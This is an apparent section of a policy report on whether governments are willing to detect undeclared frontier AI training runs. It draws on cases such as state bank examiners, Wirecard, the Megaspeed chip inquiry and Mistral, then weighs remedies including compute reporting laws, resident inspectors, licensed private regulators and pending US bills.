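Unwillingness requires only a superior with other priorities, not the action by industry that capture requires under Carpenter and Moss's definition. Even if an agency's analysts are honest, skilled and right about a training run, a minister can overrule them, cut their budget, move them to another office or forbid them to publish. None of this changes the agency's legal powers, so someone who read only the law would think the agency was as strong as before.

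Capture and a government's own reluctance to look often overlap. The party secretary who protected Fuzhou's cryptocurrency mine took bribes, but he may also have wanted a success for his city. A rough way to separate the two is to ask what would happen if companies stopped lobbying and hiring officials. A captured agency should gradually become stricter, while a government that thinks its security depends on building AI quickly would stay as lenient as before.

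### Two examiners for the same bank

Willingness is hard to measure because an official who seems lenient may have had easier cases. American banking comes close to a fair test. Under a 1994 law, state and federal supervisors take turns examining many of the same banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The federal examiners come from the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The law sets the rotation in advance, so a bank can't pick its examiner, and federal examiners don't arrive only when a bank is in trouble.

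*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare how the two kinds of supervisor rated the same bank under the same rules. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5, based on six components, including the bank's capital, loan quality and management. The study covered state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

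Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners also raised ratings more often, which partly undid the federal downgrades. The gap was largest for the management component, where an examiner has the most room for judgement.

State supervisors were more lenient mainly because they cared about the local economy. Local unemployment explained more of the gap than any other factor tested, and the supervisors' own future jobs had little to do with it. The gap also widened when local conditions were bad, which is when a bank most needs a strict examiner. A shortage of money and skilled staff explained some of the rest, so these supervisors lacked both willingness and capacity.

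The finding on capture is less certain than the gap in ratings. The abstract of the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* reports no support for self-interest, including the revolving door, as an explanation. But in their 2012 draft, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that capture by local industry and the characteristics of supervisory staff could explain some of the differences between states.

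States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and their banks were less likely to repay government aid after the 2008 crisis. Leniency may not have caused all of this, since a weak economy can produce both lenient supervisors and failing banks. But the gap between a bank's state and federal ratings also helped predict whether it would later fail, as one would expect if lenient examiners had let banks put off fixing their problems.

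Federal officials were stricter with banks than state supervisors were because one state's unemployment mattered less to them. The United States as a whole stands to gain from frontier AI, so here the federal government may have the same reason to be lenient that state supervisors had. That would fit the last two years, in which California, New York and Illinois passed AI laws while the federal government revoked its own reporting requirement.

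### The Wirecard case

Wirecard, a payments company near Munich, joined Germany's main share index in 2018, and many Germans saw it as a rare home-grown technology success. BaFin, the country's financial supervisor, had already received serious warnings about the company. In 2016 short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, published a long report accusing Wirecard of fraud, and BaFin investigated the short sellers.

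On 30 January 2019 the Financial Times reported that Wirecard suspected one of its executives in Singapore of using forged contracts. BaFin asked a private accounting panel, FREP, to examine the company's books. But BaFin also banned investors from taking new short positions in Wirecard for two months, which it had never done before for a single company. In April it filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists and several short sellers, accusing them of market manipulation.

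German leaders continued to support Wirecard. In September 2019 Chancellor Angela Merkel spoke up in Beijing for its plan to buy a Chinese payments firm. She later told a parliamentary inquiry that she had not known of serious irregularities at the time.

Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, when €1.9 billion went missing from its balance sheet, according to Commercial Payments International's *ESMA find loopholes in German supervision of Wirecard’s financial reporting*. Prosecutors suspected its former chief executive, Markus Braun, and others of defrauding creditors of €3.2 billion. All denied wrongdoing, according to Oman Observer's *EU watchdog slams Germany for lapses in Wirecard fraud*.

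The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national supervisors, published its review that November. In a speech to the European Parliament a month later, ESMA (2020) said it was worried about independence, but not about the resources that BaFin and the accounting panel had devoted to Wirecard. BaFin had sent the finance ministry frequent, detailed reports on the case, sometimes before acting, which increased the risk of political influence. According to EU Reporter's *ESMA identifies deficiencies in German supervision of Wirecard financial reporting* (2020), BaFin also lacked information about which of its employees owned shares in the companies it supervised.

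ESMA found a risk of influence, which is weaker than evidence that the ministry told BaFin to protect Wirecard. BaFin may have believed that speculators were attacking a sound company. ESMA itself had approved the ban on short selling in 2019, so the mistake wasn't only Germany's. Better Finance (2020), a group representing investors, complained that ESMA had not looked at how BaFin handled the newspaper's warnings. That is a large gap, because those warnings are the best evidence of what BaFin could have known.

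BaFin spent real effort investigating the wrong suspects. An AI agency could do the same if a rival company or a former engineer reported an undeclared training run at a developer the government was proud of. The agency might start by asking who had leaked the information and whether they had bet against the developer's shares.

### Why speed can matter more than knowledge

If officials think a rival country is only months behind in AI, delaying a domestic developer looks like a certain and immediate loss, while the danger an inspection might uncover is uncertain. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes such a decision. A draft of President Trump's June 2026 order gave the government 90 days to review new models before release. Trump rejected it because he worried it would stifle innovation, and the order he signed offers companies voluntary testing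 for up to 30 days.

This reasoning can keep a government ignorant. Suppose an inspection would delay the developer by 10 days, which officials count as 10 days of lost national lead. They think it has a 5% chance of revealing a danger, and that preventing the danger would be worth 150 days of lead. The expected benefit is 7.5 days, less than the 10 lost, so they don't inspect. If preventing the danger were really worth 400 days, the expected benefit would be 20 days and they should have inspected, but they might need the inspection to find that out.

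By the same arithmetic, a simple duty to report is worthwhile. Even if a notice were only a tenth as likely as an inspection to reveal the danger, its expected benefit on the lower estimate would be 0.75 days, or 18 hours, and a developer can write one in a few hours. A government in a race therefore has a much better reason to avoid long reviews than to avoid knowing about training runs.

Officials may still not want notice of a violation, because once a ministry has a document showing one, a judge, a legislator or a journalist can ask why the ministry did nothing. If the ministry has already decided not to slow its developers down, the document brings it only risk. It may also worry that a file on its leading developer's plans will leak to a rival.

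Competition can also make a government more curious, since it needs to know what its companies' models can do if it wants to use them in its armed forces or protect them from theft. Trump's June order told the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to a letter to the White House (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Competition may therefore lead a government to look in secret. But these testers would see models that companies chose to submit shortly before release, so they would be unlikely to learn of an undeclared training run.

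### The White House and CAISSI

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, made the administration's priorities clear when he renamed the AI Safety Institute CAISI in June 2025. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

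The center kept testing models and expanded its work with AI companies in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But its political position was weakening. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Collin Burns as director after only days in April, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, where he had worked. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the center's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation.

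The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told the center in June to stop publishing its reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account. The pause was to last while the administration carried out the June order, and it came amid concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. The center would still test models and work with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

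Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House later that month asking it to let the center publish where possible. He pointed out that the center's public reports had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An administration concerned only with beating China would presumably have wanted more such reports, so security or a struggle over who controls testing is a more likely motive for the pause than competition with China.

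The pause has lasted longer than the original explanation suggested. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November the center was still not publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in an article carried by ABC News. Carrying out the order may involve more than finishing the framework, and the security concerns remain. Still, outsiders now cannot see what the center finds.

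The center's independence has also become uncertain. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that officials could soften the center's findings to please the AI industry. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

Reuters, relaying a report by The Information, wrote that a White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason for bringing the center's leadership closer to the White House. The three officials due to move would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. A senior Commerce official also said that Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center six months earlier. If so, the change in who runs the center was partly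 agreed, and not simply a defeat for Lutnick.

The center's acting director, who also runs its much larger parent institute, can object to the White House's plans but probably has less time and authority to do so than a permanent director would.

The center's small budget is weaker evidence of unwillingness. Lawmakers tried to authorise more money in June, but a procedural ceiling stopped them, Transformer reports. No public evidence shows that officials have changed a test result. The center's lack of influence on decisions is a clearer problem. According to Transformer, it seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government restricted access to them in June, but the results apparently had little influence on what followed. Anyone at the center who noticed a suspicious training run might also struggle to get officials to act.

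### The Megaspeed inquiry

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's AI chips. US investigators suspected it of sending some of them to China in breach of export controls. The case concerns chips rather than a training run, but it shows what can happen after an agency notices a possible violation.

The Departments of Commerce and Justice gave the official account in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. Most of the competing account comes from unnamed current and former officials who spoke to The New York Times. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) and Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) reproduce parts of the newspaper's report. The table presents the two accounts separately.

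| Date | Official statement | Allegations from unnamed officials |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce's own monitoring finds suspicious activity, and it opens an investigation | None that conflict |
| May–June 2025 | Commerce requests Nvidia's sales records, then inspects Megaspeed with Singapore's police and interviews its chief executive; Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed | None that conflict |
| August 2025 | No mention of any contact from Nvidia's lawyer | Nvidia's general counsel emails the investigators and says a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, has allowed him to ask about the case; they decline to meet him |
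| Later in 2025 | Justice takes the lead in a criminal investigation following the inspection | Justice asks Commerce to pause its work, because the contact might have tainted the case |

The two accounts agree on most of the sequence but differ on why the case was handed over. In the official version, the handover was the normal next step after a successful inspection. In the unofficial version, some of Kessler's investigators thought his dealings with Nvidia had broken procedure. A Commerce official told the Times that when Kessler saw the emails, he told the investigators to follow procedure strictly in handling the case.

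Even in the unofficial account, some details suggest that officials were not simply burying the case. The investigators refused the meeting, and the people who described the transfer said its purpose was to protect the investigation. A criminal inquiry at the Justice Department can also lead to much heavier penalties than an administrative one. But prosecutors had announced no charges by 1 December 2026, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a timeline based on news reports and official documents.

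A cabinet member's on-the-record statement is better evidence of unwillingness. The Commerce Department runs the Entity List, which names foreign companies that Americans need a licence to sell certain goods to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the Treasury, State and War departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but said that he "might have delayed it", according to Public Trust Tracker.

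Bessent and Lutnick have clashed over this, so Bessent had a motive to blame Commerce. Megaspeed already knew it was under investigation, because American agents had visited its premises in June 2025 and interviewed its chief executive, so a wish to avoid alerting the company would not explain the delay in listing it. Commerce may have had another reason to wait, but it has not made one public.

The delay may have mattered. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on Malaysian trade records. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia said it had stopped all sales to the company. Each chip is about two and a half times as fast as an H100. Used together on one training run at 40% utilisation, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 66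 days in the 16-bit format, or about 33 days in the faster 8-bit format. Bloomberg didn't show that the chips ended up in China or that anyone used them for training.

Bloomberg also found that Nvidia had told US officials that Megaspeed bought 50,000 fewer chips through hardware partners than it actually had. Nvidia told Bloomberg in November 2025 that its inventory checks had found everything in place, and a month later that it had checked more warehouses, which held the missing hardware. It also said it had asked the US government whether it needed to stop supplying Megaspeed, and that the government had said no. An honest supplier might reasonably take that answer as permission to keep supplying the company.

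If the critics are right, the first three steps of the detection chain worked. The Commerce Department recorded the suspicious activity, its investigators had the evidence, and they understood it. The problem was the last step, where the decision was up to a department that is also responsible for promoting American business. Some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI out of the department for a similar reason, according to Transformer.

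### France, Mistral and the AI Act

Europe's best-known example of a government protecting a domestic developer arose while the law was still being written. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add binding duties for makers of foundation models, the large general models behind chatbots. Mistral, a French company founded two months earlier by researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta, was starting to build such models. French ministers feared that the duties would hold Mistral back while American companies pulled further ahead.

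In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for these models. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish basic information about each model, with no penalties at first. Negotiations on the whole AI Act nearly broke down over this dispute.

The industry was involved. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, advised Mistral, held shares in it and campaigned publicly against strict rules. But President Emmanuel Macron had wanted French AI companies for years before Mistral existed. He would probably have resisted the rules even without lobbying, though perhaps less hard, so the episode looks like a mixture of capture and national ambition.

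France lost most of the argument. The December 2023 deal contained binding duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Macron complained days later that Europe was regulating things it would no longer produce, but France joined the other member states in approving the text in February 2024. France did get concessions, including lighter duties for many openly released models. The threshold also helped Mistral, whose models at the time were almost certainly below it.

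Weeks after that vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment. Several members of the European Parliament were angry because supporters of lighter rules had presented Mistral as Europe's independent alternative to the American companies. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive joined other European business leaders to ask for a two-year pause in applying the Act. The Commission refused to delay the duties on general-purpose models, and Mistral signed the EU's code of practice the same month.

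The AI Act also gives the Commission, rather than national governments, the power to supervise general-purpose models. If Mistral failed to report a training run, officials in Brussels would decide whether to investigate, and they have less at stake in one French company than the French government does. This resembles sending the federal examiner every time. But the Commission is not fully independent of member states, which help set its budget and can press it in private.

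### Signs that governments will look

The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI developers even though the administration wants developers to move fast. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. The agency could act without an AI law because it already had the power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices.

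The inquiry is good evidence that the US government is sometimes willing to look. It is weaker evidence that anyone would find an undeclared training run, because it concerns well-known companies and followed a series of public incidents. Officials who don't want to slow an industry down may still investigate it once voters are worried.

Congress is looking as well. The Republican chairs of three House committees asked Nvidia's chief executive to attend a closed briefing on Megaspeed in November. Outlook India's *Did Nvidia's Intervention Affect A US Investigation Into Suspected China Chip Diversion?* (2026) reports that Democrats are separately investigating whether Nvidia's contacts with Commerce officials influenced the inquiry. But by then the events were more than a year old. A congressional inquiry can make officials more careful next time, but it is too slow to catch a three-month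 training run.

The federal government has also acted quickly against one developer. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that had investigated Megaspeed, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. According to the Brennan Center, the bureau apparently acted on a tip from another company about a weakness in the models' safeguards. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military and surveillance uses. A federal judge found that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of power.

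The Brennan Center notes that the bureau's order raised questions about whether the earlier dispute had played a part. The administration's allies denied that it had. Either way, a government can be more willing to investigate some companies than others. It might search eagerly for an unreported training run at a developer it distrusts but accept a friendly developer's explanation without checking.

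State laws make it harder for one reluctant government to stop all oversight. A president can leave a federal post vacant, but he can't tell California's attorney general which violations to pursue. But states also have reasons to be lenient. California collects taxes from many of the leading developers and their employees, which puts its officials in much the same position as the state bank supervisors.

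### Good reasons for secrecy and restraint

A government that says nothing may still be looking. Prosecutors usually keep quiet about an investigation so that suspects don't destroy evidence. The two departments said they made an exception in their statement on Megaspeed because of the amount of public attention. A detailed report on a model's hacking abilities could help criminals choose which model to use. Intelligence agencies that learned of a training run from a secret source might have to hide that they knew.

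Officials can also decide not to act for reasons unrelated to favouritism, though from outside these decisions look the same as unwillingness. Putting an innocent company on the Entity List can ruin it. A new agency with a weak case may be wise to wait for a better one, since losing in court could limit its powers for years.

Keeping information from the public is different from keeping it from other officials who could use it. The pause in CAISI's reports left the center free to share results within the government, which fits the security explanation. Singapore's government, however, asked the United States for help with its own Megaspeed inquiry in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker.

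The security explanation also fits less well with the White House's secrecy about its testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. The White House could presumably have published an edited version. Parts of the framework may well be sensitive, but rules for how companies submit models need not contain test results.

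## What would make a regulator more likely to notice?

The cheapest improvement would probably be a law requiring utilities, cloud providers and chip sellers to report large computing sites to one AI agency. The reports would keep arriving even if the agency's leaders did not want to look. Congress has focused on testing models before release. The three main bills of December 2026 would do more to help officials check known developers than to help them find one they have missed.

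### Money, pay and borrowed engineers

An agency that lacks engineers could hire them by charging the industry for supervision. If twelve developers equally shared the $84 million a year that IFP thinks CAISI needs, each would pay $7 million a year. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every hour and a half in the third quarter of 2026.

Fees from regulated companies can come with conditions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies since 1992 and used the money to hire reviewers, which sped up approvals. In return, it accepted deadlines for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have subsequent safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data.

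An agency funded by fees can also come to depend on its largest payer. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, got up to 15% of its revenue from one of them, Washington Mutual. A Senate investigation found that the office's examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but that their superiors did not force the bank to fix them. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008. Savings banks could also switch to another regulator and take their fees with them. An AI agency with a dozen payers would face the same pressure unless the law fixed the fee and gave developers no other agency to choose.

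Higher pay has a mixed record too. About a third of the SEC's staff left between 1998 and 2000, and in 2002 Congress let the agency match bank regulators' pay. Its worst failures over Madoff came after that, between 2004 and 2006. Better pay may have kept more lawyers at the SEC, but the agency still had no options trader on the Madoff case.

Congress has considered both remedies for CAISI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a draft bill in June from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would have authorised $100 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2029, plus licensing fees, and let it pay more for technical experts. But the center's powers would have expired three years after the bill became law, and few engineers would take a large pay cut for a job that might disappear so soon. Congress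 would also still have had to provide the money, because an authorisation only permits spending.

The government already employs some of the people an AI agency needs. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has more than 37,000 AI-capable chips, so its operators know what a very large job looks like in a log. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Todd Young and Maria Cantwell, would have the Commerce and Energy departments set up a joint testing programme that could use the national laboratories' experts and computers. An agency could borrow a few of these experts for a month when a suspicious site turned up, rather than recruit them permanently.

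But that bill would give no new enforcement powers to CAISI, which would assess AI systems using only public or volunteered information. More money and better engineers would help an agency understand the evidence it receives, but would not give it evidence of an undeclared run.

### Records that arrive without a request

The file on a data centre often stays with the county or utility that created it. A reporting law could fix this by requiring the same short form from everyone who deals with a large site. The form would give the address, the power capacity, the expected opening date, and the true names of the owner and the main tenant. An analyst would no longer have to work out that Balloonist and Degas LLC were both Meta.

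A regulator would be more likely to notice frontier training if reporting started at a smaller site size. With chips as efficient as those at Abilene, a site of about 17 MW could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, and one of 1.7 MW could perform 10^25. The federal register of customers using 50 MW or more would therefore leave out some sites that could exceed California's threshold, but a 15 MW cut-off would include them. The agency would also have to add up the power each tenant uses across its sites, since one training run can use several.

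American banks have a similar duty to report cash transactions above $10,000 to a Treasury office, and they file about 20 million of these reports a year. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that investigators had looked at only about 5% of the reports filed over a decade. An AI agency would receive perhaps a few thousand forms a year, so a small team could read them all.

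The nearest attempt for AI was a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, which would have required cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models with potentially dangerous uses. It did not cover American customers, so it would have been little help in finding domestic training runs.

A national list of AI sites and their tenants would be valuable to competitors, foreign spies and saboteurs. It would also reveal developers' expansion plans months before they announced them. Personal privacy is a smaller problem because most of the records concern companies, but a rule on chip sales would need a high minimum quantity to avoid covering universities and individual buyers. The government could limit the form to a few facts, record who opens each file and make leaking a crime, as it already does with tax returns.

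Secrecy rules can also be too strict. Under Young and Cantwell's bill, only CAISI and the company itself could see confidential material the company had volunteered, and other agencies could get only anonymised totals. This makes sense for voluntary testing, since companies would otherwise share less. But in a reporting law, the same wording would stop CAISI from passing evidence of a violation to whoever could act on it.

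Automatic reports would help most under officials who do not want to look. In the earlier example, an agency succeeds at each step 95% of the time under a keen director and 65% under a reluctant one. If the law made the first two steps automatic, the share of runs the agency caught would rise from 81% to 90% under the keen director, but from 18% to 42% under the reluctant one. Somebody would still have to interpret the reports and decide to act, and the reports would not show what the chips were computing.

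### Inspectors inside the company

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s. Most sites have at least two. The plant must give them an office and the same access as its own employees, and nobody may warn the staff that an inspector is coming. The NRC normally moves inspectors after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the people they watch.

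Resident inspectors make a regulator less dependent on what a firm chooses to tell it, but they do not always understand what they see. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had been leaking for years and had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel on top of the reactor. A lining less than a centimetre thick was holding in the pressure. The GAO (2004) found that the NRC's inspectors knew there was acid on the reactor but had not realised how serious it was.

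NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but their superiors let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that they did so in large part because of the cost to the owner, FirstEnergy. The company later paid $28 million to settle criminal charges over false statements to the NRC. So even with permanent access to the site, the regulator was misled by the firm and failed to interpret the evidence it had and act on it.

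An AI inspector would be more useful at the developer's offices, with access to the software that assigns jobs to chips at all its sites, than walking around a data centre, where she would learn little. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 per person, two inspectors for each of a dozen developers would cost about $8.4 million a year, compared with $280 million for two at each of 400 data centres.

Such inspectors would make it very hard for a known developer to start a large run unnoticed, but they could not detect one at a company where none were stationed. Government inspectors would also face the pay gap described earlier, which is one reason to use outside auditors. The Gujarat experiment suggests that auditors are far more honest when someone other than the firm they audit assigns and pays them.

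### Separating promotion from regulation

A regulator that must also help its industry grow has a reason not to find problems. The US Atomic Energy Commission had both jobs from 1954. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own safety researchers testified that it had brushed aside their doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and split its work between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over regulation, and a separate agency for research and development.

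The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island happened in March 1979, just over four years after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work. A presidential commission found that the NRC was still somewhat inclined to promote nuclear power, as its predecessor had been. Many NRC staff had come from the old agency, and the NRC concentrated on licensing new plants.

The NRC had also received a warning. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse and operators misread what was happening, much as operators later did at Three Mile Island. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent more than a year trying to get his superiors to take such problems seriously. He reached two commissioners six days before the Three Mile Island accident. The break-up had removed a conflict of interest without creating a way for an inspector's warning to reach the top.

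The example of offshore drilling is less encouraging. The Minerals Management Service sold drilling leases, collected billions of dollars a year from them, and inspected the rigs for safety. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 people, the Interior Department split the service into an office that collected the money, a bureau that managed leasing, and a bureau that enforced safety rules.

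In 2016 the GAO reported that the safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement. The new bureau still answered to the interior secretary, whose department earned money from drilling. In 2019 the department relaxed parts of a safety rule it had adopted because of the disaster.

Neither case shows how the agency would have done without a break-up, and both might have done worse. But moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department would probably achieve little if the same people went with it and reported to another official who wanted faster AI development. The NRC's design offers more protection, because five commissioners with overlapping terms run it and no cabinet secretary can overrule them.

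### Terms, publication and overlapping agencies

Fixed terms could have helped CAISI, which lost two directors in 2026. But a term protects an official only if the president cannot end it early. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could fire the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. In June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the NRC, four years before his term was due to end. Fixed terms may now do little more than draw attention to a dismissal.

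Requiring an agency to publish its work can be cheap and effective. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers that received large fines. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that one press release improved compliance at nearby workplaces in the same industry as much as 210 inspections would have.

That study concerns employers' behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about a reluctant regulator. An AI law could require an agency to publish each year how many notices it received, how many large sites it screened and how many it investigated. These totals would not reveal any company's secrets. If the agency had screened no sites, legislators and journalists could ask why. But an official who wanted a respectable total could screen the easiest sites and skip the doubtful ones.

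Giving two agencies the same job helps more if they have different superiors. The agency in the earlier example caught 41% of runs, or 6% under an unwilling superior. Two such agencies working independently would together catch about 65%. If one superior were unwilling, they would catch 45%, still more than a single agency with a willing superior. If both agencies answered to the same unwilling government, they would catch 12%. An American version would therefore work better with a federal agency and a state one than with two offices of the Commerce Department.

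Overlapping oversight would make developers answer similar questions twice, and each agency might assume that the other was looking. A second agency also adds little if the two do not talk to each other, as with the SEC's overlapping examinations of Madoff.

### Licensed private regulators

Governments could instead let private organisations do most of the supervision. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would take away the licence of any that failed.

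Supporters think this would get around the government's hiring problems. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that it would draw on the AI industry's own specialists and their greater capacity. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that somebody has to develop the science of testing quickly, because nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe. According to the article, the best independent work comes from small organisations such as METR, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and a licence could give them a legal right to that access.

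One objection is that developers will shop for the most lenient regulator, and there is good evidence of this in other industries. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests carried out by private garages in New York State, and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that the two largest American rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated, gave higher and less informative ratings as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share.

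A government could stop companies from shopping for a lenient regulator by assigning the private regulators itself, as in Gujarat, but then the regulators would no longer compete for customers. They could still compete for licences if the government had a good way to tell which of them did the best work. The government could assess their checks of training compute much more easily than their judgements of a model's dangers.

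Private regulators also supervise only their own clients. None of them would earn anything by finding a developer that had never signed up.

### The three bills before Congress

Three proposed bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, and Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Obernolte first proposed in July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three.

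| Bill | Who tests the models | What happens before release | What it could add to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, though the government can block a dangerous model | Probably a register of large developers, which the July version included |
| MONITOR | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs the government's approval | Little until a model is nearly ready for release |
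| SAFE AI (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block it | Evaluators who might see a run while it is under way |

SAFE would help most with detection. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. According to Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could also make developers set and keep to limits on how fast their models improve or on the inputs used to develop them. Those inputs presumably include compute, and a regulator enforcing a compute limit would need to see computing jobs as they ran.

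SAFE's drawback is that most of it would not take effect for 18 months, long enough for a company to finish six 13-week training runs. The commerce secretary would almost immediately gain the power to issue emergency halting orders, but could use it only against a model somebody had noticed.

FRONTIER and MONITOR would need fewer government engineers. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard. Their independence will depend heavily on who chooses and pays them. If developers do, both bills will repeat the weakness of Gujarat's old system. The July version of FRONTIER would have required the GAO to report annually on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong. That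 might expose lenient auditors, but only after they had approved some models.

The July version was also useful because it covered companies according to how much they spent on AI research and development, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. The hypothetical developer that spread 10^27 FLOP over experiments and five smaller models would fall below California's compute threshold, but a spending test could cover it. Large developers would also have had to disclose their owners and join a public register, so a cloud provider or former employee could have noticed that a company was missing.

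It would also have required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists loss of control over a model as an incident even if no one is hurt, whereas California counts it only if someone is. Some of these reports could have revealed models the government did not know about.

Capacity was a weak point of the July bill. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticises how little the bill did to set up the office that would administer it. That office would have had 180 days to write rules, including those on safety frameworks and on licensing the verifiers.

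All three bills keep the regulator in the Commerce Department, despite the dispute over Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues don't mention a search for undeclared training in any of them. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bills and could add such a search then.

Lawmakers could quickly bring into force a duty for utilities and cloud providers to report how much power and how many chips their customers use, because these companies already have the figures and reporting them does not require new testing methods. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised an OpenAI proposal for federal AI rules because its most important requirements, such as evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that do not exist yet. Testing under the three bills will have the same problem.

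### Is frontier development worth regulating at all?

Some critics think no remedies will make this kind of regulation work. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that governments cannot keep powerful AI limited to a few developers for long, because knowledge spreads and the cost of reaching any given level of ability keeps falling. They say that enforcing limits on development would require increasingly intrusive surveillance. They would rather make society resilient to powerful models, whoever builds them, for example by strengthening computer security.

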